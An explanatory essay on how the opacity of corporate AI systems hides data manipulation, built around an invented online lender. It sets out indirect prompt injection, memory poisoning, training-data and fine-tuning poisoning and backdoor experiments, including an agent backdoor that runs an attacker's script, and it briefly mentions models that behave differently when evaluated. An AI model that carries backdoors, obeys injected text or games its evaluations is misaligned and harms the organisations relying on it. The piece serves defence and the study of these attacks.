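# How the complexity and opacity of corporate AI systems let data be manipulated and abuse go unseen

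## How company AI systems are built and which parts cannot be inspected

A company AI system is software that uses at least one model to produce scores, text or actions for the business. A model is a set of numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. A bank may use such a system to flag suspicious payments, and a retailer may use one to answer customers' emails. Few companies build the whole system themselves. Most buy a model from a supplier, add their own records and documents, and connect the result to software that can send a message or move money. The people who depend on the system often cannot see how it reaches its outputs or what went into it. This opacity helps both outsiders who feed the system false data and insiders who want to avoid scrutiny.

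*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference work on attacks against AI, divides AI systems into predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to a case, and generative AI, which produces new content. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, are generative. When NIST published the work in March 2025, most industrial uses of AI were still predictive.

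The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In data up to 3 May 2026, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees said they had, compared with 19.8% of all firms and 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites Census figures of 33% for these large firms in January and 42% in August, compared with 22% for all firms. Figures from before November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

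Other surveys report much higher AI use. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade report on a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, 78% of American firms use some form of AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found a rate of 18% in Census data from the same winter, so growth in adoption cannot explain the gap. They also found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. A count of firms also misses employees who use AI on their own. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% with a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

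### A lender with three systems

Take an invented company: a lender with 400 employees that makes personal loans online.

The lender's fraud-scoring model reads about 200 fields from each loan application, such as stated income, employer and the device the applicant used, and returns a probability of fraud. Applications that score above 0.7 go to an investigator, and the rest proceed automatically. The lender trains the model in-house every quarter.

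Its document assistant answers employees' questions about policies, contracts and procedures. The language model behind it belongs to a supplier.

The same supplier's model runs the support agent. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act as well as answer. This one reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up accounts, changes contact details, refunds fees of up to $100 and passes difficult tickets to a person.

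### From training data to audit log

The fraud model learns from four years of past applications, each labeled "fraud" or "genuine" based on an investigator's finding or the loan's later history. The lender owns these records and can look up any of them, but applicants typed in most of the fields and a credit bureau supplied others. The supplier's language model learned from a far larger body of text, much of it from the public internet. Strangers wrote that text, the supplier chose and filtered it, and the lender cannot see any of it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that scraping data from many public sources makes models more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change what a model learns.

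The supplier trains the model on the text in stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The supplier then trains it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better. The lender uses the finished model through an API, a connection that sends text to the model and returns its response, so only the supplier can examine the weights. If the lender had picked a model with openly released weights, it could keep them on its own machines and run any test on them, but it might still not know what the training text contained.

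The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. The lender's compliance team chose 3,000 past questions with approved answers, and the supplier ran the training. The lender can read every example but cannot see how the examples changed the weights. The supplier can compare the weights before and after training but does not know whether an answer about the lender's hardship policy is correct.

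The language model's weights contain nothing about a policy that changed last week. The document assistant therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retrieval system looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Software splits the lender's 40,000 documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts an employee's question the same way, finds the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's input with the question. Every document can be inspected, but nobody reads all 40,000. Anyone who can save a file to the shared drive can add passages to the collection the software searches, and so can outside brokers, because the lender files their emails automatically.

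The support agent also keeps notes between conversations, such as how a customer prefers to receive refunds. It bases these notes on customers' messages. The lender's engineers can read the notes if they think to look. Planting false facts or instructions in them is called memory poisoning.

To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of text that names the tool and gives details such as an account number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the agent closes the ticket. The lender's engineers wrote the tools and set the $100 limit, and any colleague can check that code, but they can't tell from it when the model will call each tool. The customer's email, the stored notes and the lender's own instructions reach the model as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications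 to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. In the LLM version, called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

The system's output is a score, an answer or an action. Investigators see the applications that score above 0.7, and nobody looks at the ones below. An employee sees the assistant's answer, perhaps with links to the passages it is based on. An $80 refund goes through without anyone reviewing it.

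An audit log records who or what accessed or changed something, and when. The lender's log shows that the agent refunded $80 on a certain ticket at 14:07. It includes the text that went into the model only if the engineers chose to keep it. The lender can't see the supplier's own records, such as which version of the model answered, unless the contract allows it. The lender would also need provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it, but for the supplier's model it has only a name and a version number.

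Applications that the fraud model passes become next quarter's training examples of genuine customers, unless the loans go bad first. *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications* (Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson, 2020) lists such feedback loops among the features that make securing AI different from securing other software, because anyone who distorts the outputs also distorts later training.

### Why nobody can review a learned rule line by line

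Suppose the lender still used a handwritten rule that refers any application whose phone number appears on three others. A reviewer could read the rule, ask why the threshold is three, and find out who wrote it. If someone changed the three to thirty, comparing the old and new files would show the altered line.

The fraud model has no such lines. It consists of 800 small decision trees, each of which applies up to six yes-or-no tests to an application and outputs a number. The software adds the 800 numbers to get a total, F, and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). A person can read any one tree, but the score depends on the sum of all 800. Six levels of tests give a tree up to 64 end points, so the model can have as many as 51,200. An odd branch in tree 412 may come from tampered data, or it may be a harmless correction of an error in tree 411. Comparing versions does not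 help much either, since each quarter's training produces 800 new trees.

A language model is even harder to inspect. Someone who checked one weight per second would need about 220 years to get through a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, and no single weight represents a condition that a reviewer could approve or remove. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people who are competent in principle to understand a system may find that it has too many weights and connections to examine in practice.

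The remaining option is testing, which only covers inputs that somebody thinks to try. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible triggers. Software that estimates which fields raised or lowered a score can narrow a search, but investigators soon reach its limits.

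### Secrecy, skill, scale and suppliers

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The first is deliberate secrecy, by which a company or a state protects itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code is specialist work. The third is the scale and character of learned models, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes Burrell on the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

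The lender's system is opaque in all three ways. The lender does not tell applicants which fields raise a fraud score, because fraudsters would adjust their answers. The head of compliance cannot follow the model's code, though one of the lender's data scientists could explain it. Even the data scientist cannot explain why the model's 800 decision trees together gave one applicant a score of 0.71.

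Disclosure would remove only some of this opacity. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its statistics are simple enough for any trained reviewer to assess, but trade-secret protection prevents this. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but still allowed the tool, with written warnings and a bar on letting the score determine a sentence. The most capable recent models are at the other end of Rost's range. Some of them detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even full access to weights and training logs does not restore oversight. Rost was the only rater of the six cases and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. *The What, the Why, and the How* is more pessimistic about secrecy, which it describes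 as hard to remove and sometimes not worth removing, but more optimistic that explanations can help with opacity that comes from readers' lack of skill or from the systems' scale. The two views are compatible, because disclosure would end secrecy only where someone could compel it, and often nobody can.

The lender also faces secrecy as a customer. In July 2025 researchers met 12 participants from six US government agencies to discuss the security of the software that agencies buy. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendors resisted requests for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. Some handed over partial lists and others claimed that they could not produce one. Participants also complained that the data behind language models are not public. Comments from 12 anonymous participants cannot show how common such refusals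 are, but one participant said that their agency's size had given it effective leverage, which a lender with 400 employees does not have.

Supplier opacity compounds the other kinds. The supplier keeps secrets and does not fully understand how its own model works, so even with full disclosure the lender would learn what went into the model but not how it works. Some customers did not set out to buy a model. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 54% of AI users in a Goldman Sachs survey had it through features of existing software, though the survey covered graduates of the bank's small-business programme, who are not a typical group. Regulators and researchers are worse placed than any customer. Saeri and colleagues note that they cannot inspect how a company manages the risks of its AI and have to rely largely on what it discloses.

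### Complexity adds entrances, opacity delays discovery

Complexity, as distinct from opacity, is the number of parts in a system and of connections between them. Each new part gives data another way in. When the lender connected brokers' emails to the document index, it added a route for data that the fraud model never had. A system can be complex without being opaque. For example, a patient reviewer can check all fifty components of a system if they run on readable code. COMPAS is a fairly simple tool, but it is opaque because outsiders cannot inspect how it works.

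Opacity makes tampering take longer to notice. Companies use these systems to find patterns that people miss, so, as Shukla and colleagues explain, a manager can't tell from a surprising output alone whether it is a real discovery or the result of tampering. Suppose the lender's fraud model starts passing a run of applications that all name the same employer. That employer's staff may be good customers, or someone may have tampered with the system. An analyst could find out in an afternoon if the model were a handwritten rule, but with 800 trees she may have to wait months for missed payments.

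Underreporting also affects public counts of AI incidents. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents that a public database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse of AI tools accounted for 81 and unreliable outputs for 36. Only seven involved the supply chain, meaning models, data or software from third parties. Huwyler suspects that the counts for bias and for drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) are low because companies don't report internal problems. Covert tampering would be at least as easy to miss, so the low supply-chain count is weak evidence that tampering is rare.

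### What attackers want, what they can reach and what they know

Security specialists classify attacks by the property they damage. An attack on integrity makes a system produce a wrong result that suits the attacker, such as a low fraud score for a stolen identity. An attack on confidentiality extracts information, such as another customer's address from the support agent. An attack on availability slows or stops the service. Vassilev and colleagues keep this division but call the second category "privacy" and include theft of the model itself in it. For generative systems they add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

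What an attacker can achieve depends on their access to the system. NIST's taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. Its list for generative systems also includes control of resources, such as the documents a model reads while it works.

| Access | What the attacker can do | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insert or change examples | File applications that will later serve as training examples |
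| Labels | Choose the label on those examples; many attacks work without this | An investigator marks fraud as genuine |
| Model | Change the weights | Someone at the supplier alters the language model |
| Test data | Shape the inputs to a finished model | An applicant adjusts the stated income |
| Source code | Alter the training program or a library it uses | A contractor edits the quarterly training script |
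| Queries | Send inputs and observe the outputs | A fraud ring submits many applications and notes which pass |
| Resources | Change what the model reads at run time | A broker emails a doctored rate sheet |

In an evasion attack, someone shapes an input so that a deployed model misjudges it. This doesn't change the model and requires only the access that every applicant has. A backdoor attack usually requires one kind of access to plant the behaviour during training and another to present the trigger afterwards. An attacker who controls the training code can plant a backdoor without altering the training data.

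The last way to classify attacks is by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge, including the training data and design. The lender's own data scientist would start with nearly this much. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the same interface as ordinary users. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, as when someone knows a model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. An attacker who starts with little knowledge can sometimes gain more by sending many queries, using the answers to build a copy that behaves much like the original, and studying the copy. A supplier's secrecy can therefore be more reliable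 at preventing customers from inspecting a system than at stopping a determined attacker.

Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use. Most knowledge of attacks and defences therefore comes from experiments. These commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker intended. A 90% rate achieved by researchers who could read the weights is weak evidence of how often a stranger with only an email account would succeed against the lender's system.

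## Corrupting the data a model learns from

Training software fits a model to every example it is given and cannot distinguish honest examples from planted ones. Anyone who can add or alter examples can therefore change what the model does without editing its code or weights. At the lender, these people include customers who make payments and strangers who publish web pages that the supplier later collects.

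### How harmless payments lift a block

Suppose the lender also screens payments on its loan accounts with a model trained on 10 million past payments. Of these, 1,000 were repayments by prepaid card, which fraudsters have used to overpay a loan with stolen money and then claim the excess back. Forty of the 1,000 were fraudulent. The lender's software blocks any payment with an estimated fraud probability above 3% until an investigator clears it.

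In the simplest case, no field separates good prepaid-card payments from bad ones, so the model gives them all the same probability, p. Training chooses the p that best fits the labels, usually by minimising

L(p) = −[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)],

where n is the number of payments of this type and k is the number of frauds among them. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = k/n. Here that is 40/1,000, or 4%, so the software blocks the payments.

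An attacker now makes 1,000 small, harmless repayments by prepaid card. Investigators clear them, and they enter the next training set labelled "genuine". The estimate falls to 40/2,000, or 2%, so the block lifts and the attacker can send fraudulent payments of this type. The added records are all accurate and make up only 0.01% of the 10 million records. Even 334 would have been enough, because 40/1,334 is just under 3%. If nothing else changed, the lender would have to confirm 21 more frauds and retrain the model before the block returned.

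A model that uses many fields is harder to corrupt with planted payments. If the real frauds came from week-old accounts and the planted payments from old ones, the model could separate the two groups and keep blocking the new accounts. The attacker has to make the planted payments resemble the real frauds in the fields the model relies on, which takes inside knowledge or a lot of probing.

Each piece of text a language model trains on shifts its weights slightly, making the model more likely to predict the tokens (words or parts of words) in that text. When thousands of documents use a phrase, one odd document has little effect. But if a phrase appears only in planted documents, no other text counteracts their effect.

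### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Some attackers just want a model to work badly. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a spam filter that learned from users' mail. They showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. They also demonstrated a narrower attack that stopped particular emails from reaching the victim.

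Like the prepaid-card scheme, that second attack caused a targeted error, in which the model keeps working for almost everyone but fails on the cases the attacker cares about. A backdoor is even narrower because it activates only when the trigger is present.

Ordinary accuracy tests reveal a general drop in a model's accuracy. They reveal a targeted error only if they include enough of the affected cases, and a backdoor only if a tester happens to try its trigger.

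### How many documents a backdoor takes

Earlier experiments on pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This assumption made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead.

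The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight combinations of model size and data three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500, scattering the documents at random through the training data.

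Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

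The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest.

The payment example helps explain this. Genuine prepaid-card payments count against the planted ones, but ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides no evidence against the backdoor. This does not explain why 100 poisoned documents were too few. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. Consistent with this, the attack in a smaller experiment needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell into the same update.

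Gibberish is easy to measure, but most attackers would want a different result, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test the models after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour in models that are not yet ready to sell.

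### From a web page to a working agent

An attacker outside the supplier first has to get the documents into the training set. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance describes two cheap ways to plant documents. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the pages, so anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning. The guidance estimates that buying enough domains often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image dataset. In the other method, frontrunning, a vandal edits Wikipedia pages just before a published snapshot is taken, so that the snapshot includes the edits before volunteers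 can remove them. The guidance cites an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, and many of them accept comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with their own in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The planted text survived the conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. The overall chance is the product of the three:

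0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The study's introduction gives 0.15%. Both figures are larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 pages in the final set would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with software that posts automatically.

That calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments were far shorter than the documents in the earlier experiments, averaging about 38 words compared with 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 such comments would create a backdoor. They also posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments. Planting text in advertisements did not work, because their content never appeared in the extracted text.

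The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text praising one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model, before further training, favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without the planted text. After further training on clean examples of instructions and safe answers, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points. Removing the question-and-answer labels from the planted text made it harder to filter but eliminated the effect in the largest model.

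Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, obtained a more worrying result with a different behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. They poisoned the pre-training text but none of the later training data. The poison was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur in an ordinary request from that company's staff.

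When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest agent, while the rare string worked on 10.5%. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent obeyed in any of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, an agent that obeyed in 8% of single attempts would score about 93%. The measure fairly reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it exaggerates the risk in any one task.

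The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. With the file-path trigger, documents that imitated conversations with an agent succeeded only 3.2% of the time. The success rate was 92.7% when ordinary-looking prose, such as notes on a software change, stated as fact that the path calls for the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites an imitated response more easily than apparent knowledge.

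Lower amounts of poison gave much weaker results, though the researchers tested these only with the rare string and with one training run at each level. The success rate was 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The researchers attribute the slight rise at the lowest level to noise. That level still amounted to 2,500 documents, so the headline result, at 0.1%, took about 500,000. Planting a command that survives the training that turns a model into an agent therefore takes more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish.

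The two studies also found opposite trends with model size. After clean training, larger models kept less of the poison's effect in the comment experiments but more of it in the agent experiments. The difference between the poisoned behaviours may explain this. Later training covers many ordinary questions and can correct a general preference for a brand, but it is unlikely to include the trigger. All of these models are far smaller than the ones a supplier would sell to the lender, so neither trend is much evidence of how those would behave.

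### Poisoned fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pre-training, and companies often get them from contractors or public collections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Meta model and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included harmful requests. Some of these requests were followed by a trigger and a compliant answer. As in pre-training, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. For the Meta model, this held even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

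An attacker can use the task itself as the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make models mention a chosen year, animal, place or name whenever they wrote a certain kind of text. They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples mixed with 10 poisoned ones. In the main test, writing a poem from a title, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. In the variant that worked best on each model, the success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models, and the highest was 91.5%.

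The models' other behavior changed little. The chosen word appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks moved by 1 percentage point on average. A company that compared benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning would see nothing unusual. In some variants, the models learned a general rule instead of a word. Ten examples containing seven different years led models to use 39 different years on average, so a search for the seven original years would miss most of the effect.

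For the lender, whose compliance team supplied 3,000 examples, the same proportion would be 30. An outside contractor who wrote some of the answers could slip in that many to make the document assistant recommend a particular debt-management firm. However, the attack would probably work less well here than it did with the poems. The success rate fell to 22.0% and 12.3% in two story-writing tasks where the input gave the model more facts to include. A question about the lender's policy also comes with a lot of input, in the form of whole passages of text. The success rate fell with longer outputs too, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words in one set of tests.

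The training method made an even larger difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a comparison of methods, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and only 4.7% when the researchers updated all the weights. Training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers cut the attack's average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%. Sun and colleagues did not test any purpose-built defences, so these two choices are the closest thing to a defence in their results. The lender would have to ask its supplier which method it uses.

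### Few confirmed cases outside the laboratory

The clearest public case involves Gmail's spam filter, which learned partly from users' reports. Spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter drew between good and bad mail. Bursztein (2018), writing from Google in *Attacks against machine learning*, said the company had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The article does not report whether any of them made the filter worse.

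More recent cases are less certain. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to get its propaganda into AI models. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just looked up, as the lender's document assistant does, so the citations do not show that any model was trained on the propaganda.

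Some people poison data as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their images so that models learn the wrong things from them. According to the article, commercial systems are hard to poison this way because their developers filter and review the data, but hospitals, banks and government agencies may be easier targets because their models often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. This is a journalist's judgement, but the prepaid-card example supports it, because 1,000 records can dominate one type of payment at one lender.

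Confirmed cases of planted backdoors are harder still to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026, grading laboratory demonstrations separately from real incidents. It found no case in which hidden behaviour lay dormant in an AI system until a trigger set off widespread damage, though parts of that sequence had occurred separately. An undiscovered backdoor would leave no public record, so the review cannot rule one out. The success rates above come from researchers who poisoned their own models and don't measure how often attackers do it.

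### Filtering and adding clean data

The joint guidance recommends software that removes statistically unusual records before training. Software that examined payments one at a time would miss the prepaid-card attack, because each payment is ordinary. A count by type would show that prepaid-card payments had doubled, but a popular new card could have the same effect. The guidance suggests that gradual change usually comes from drift and abrupt change from an attack. If an attacker spread the payments over several quarters, the change would look like drift.

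Filters for web text have a similar weakness. In the comment study, the filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their real comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the poisoned pages because they removed most pages of this kind, poisoned or not. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In another test, rewriting destroyed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims about companies. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and checking for comments added between crawls. They did not test how well these proposals work. The NSA describes filtering at this scale as a best-effort task and prescribes no exact method.

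The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This can work against the prepaid-card attack. If 4% of genuine payments of this type are fraudulent, the lender needs more than 3,000 genuine payments to bring the estimate back above 3% despite the 1,000 planted ones. The experiments published five months after the guidance showed that this is poor advice against a backdoor, because the extra data does not contain the trigger. Clean training after the poison may help more than clean data mixed in with it, but the agent experiments show that some backdoors survive this too.

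### Holding back feedback before retraining

A company can also hold back new records and check them before training on them. NSA says that user feedback needs the same security as any other training data, and that each addition requires another round of testing. If the lender waited six months before training on new payments, late fraud reports would correct some of the wrong labels. The wait would not help with the 1,000 harmless payments, whose labels are right, and it would make the model slower to learn about new kinds of fraud.

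Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. If the lender accepted at most five prepaid-card payments per customer, the attacker would need 67 accounts to plant 334 payments. This would make the attack more expensive, but the attacker could still buy accounts, and Bursztein notes that similar limits have created a busy black market for them.

Two other measures from the same article check the model itself. Before launching a new model, the lender can run it beside the old one on the same payments and investigate any type of payment that the old model blocked but the new one passes. It can also keep a fixed set of known frauds and refuse to launch a model that misses them. Either check should catch the prepaid-card attack if the test data includes the old frauds, but would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from that data. Bursztein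 gives no figures on how well these measures worked at Google.

### Training on separate partitions

One defence provably stops a limited number of planted records from changing a decision, whatever the records contain and even if nobody finds them. Suppose the lender divides its records into 101 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, trains one model on each group, and has the models vote on every payment. A planted record lands in one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 80 models vote to block a payment and 21 vote to pass it, 29 planted records cannot change the result, because 29 switched votes would still leave 51 against 50. In general, a decision with a lead of d votes is safe if there are fewer than d/2 planted records.

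To guarantee a decision against the 334 planted payments, the lender would need a lead of more than 668 votes and therefore at least 669 models. It has only 40 known prepaid-card frauds to share among them, so at least 629 models would never see one and would have little reason to block such a payment. The guarantee is useful for common cases with plenty of data, but attackers may prefer rare ones. It is too expensive for language models, because protection against 250 documents would take at least 501 separate models, each trained on a small fraction of the text.

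The NSA recommends a looser version, in which several different models have to agree. This can help if the poisoned data reaches only some of the models, but if they all learned from the same records, it can reach all of them and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

The remaining measures in the joint guidance protect data from changes after collection. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review these measures.

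A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the publisher of a dataset lists the hash of every image or page, users can recalculate it after downloading and discard whatever does not match. This stops split-view poisoning, because the new owner of an expired domain cannot produce a different page with the same hash. A digital signature adds proof of who approved a file. The guidance recommends that organisations sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the new version. It also recommends a provenance database where people can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones. If the database fails its security check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the data.

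None of this shows that the data was trustworthy in the first place. The lender could hash and sign all 1,000 planted payments without noticing anything wrong, and an employee with a valid key could sign false records. Provenance is more useful once someone suspects an attack. If the database shows which accounts made the payments and which training run used them, the lender can remove them, retrain the model and see whether the estimate returns to 4%. Without such records, it may have to discard months of good data along with the bad.

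Web text is harder to verify because a planted comment may already be on a page when a crawler first visits, and the NSA acknowledges that crawled pages have no trusted original to compare with. It suggests accepting an item only when it appears on many different sites. That would stop someone who controls a few domains but not someone who posts the same claim on 190,000 pages. The NSA advises organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check thoroughly.

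The lender does not train its own language model, so it depends on the supplier for all of this. The guidance tells customers to ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised material, and to be cautious about models that come without it. Because the certificate covers only known material, a supplier that has never looked for compromised data could sign it truthfully. The lender would learn more by asking how the supplier filters its data and what tests show that the filters work, which the guidance also recommends. The lender can apply the other measures itself to its payment records and its 3,000 fine-tuning examples.

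## Tampered models and software from suppliers

A model trained on clean data can still be unsafe, because someone can alter its weights after training or attack the software that comes with it.

### What a company takes in with a model

Suppose the lender decides to run an openly released language model on its own machines. An engineer downloads one from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Most of the download is weights, but it may include a loading script, a short program that prepares the model for use. The engineer also installs libraries, packages of code that other people maintain, and each library brings in the other libraries it needs. Connectors then link the model to the lender's email and account systems. All of these parts receive updates, which many companies install automatically.

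If the lender keeps renting its model through an API, it doesn't have to handle the weights or run the loading script, but it still needs libraries and connectors. The supplier can also replace the model without changing its name.

Malicious code in any of these parts is an ordinary program. It can read whatever the lender's machine can read, and it does damage even if nobody asks the model a question. Malicious behaviour in the weights has no effect until the model runs, and then it appears as a wrong answer or a harmful action. Antivirus software and code reviewers look for malicious programs, so they would not find this behaviour in the weights, which are only numbers. Testing the model's answers can miss malicious code, because a model can answer every question correctly while a script beside it copies passwords.

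### Model files that run programs

For years, most developers who worked in Python, the main programming language of AI, saved their models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and Python follows them when it opens the file. For example, the instructions in a harmless file might create a table, fill it with certain numbers and label it "layer 1". But some objects need special steps to rebuild, so the format also lets an instruction call almost any Python function by name, including functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker can therefore add an instruction that runs a command while the file is opening. The attacker can leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model may work normally afterwards.

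Files in Hugging Face's safetensors format contain no instructions for a computer to run. Each file starts with a list of every table's name, size and position. The rest is numbers, which the program reading the file copies into memory. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, kept the pickle format, but since early 2025 it has by default refused any instruction outside an approved list. This protection is weaker because it fails if the checking program has a mistake, and in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a serious one in earlier versions.

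Neither measure makes a loading script safe, since a script is a program by design.

### A fake OpenAI model at the top of Hugging Face

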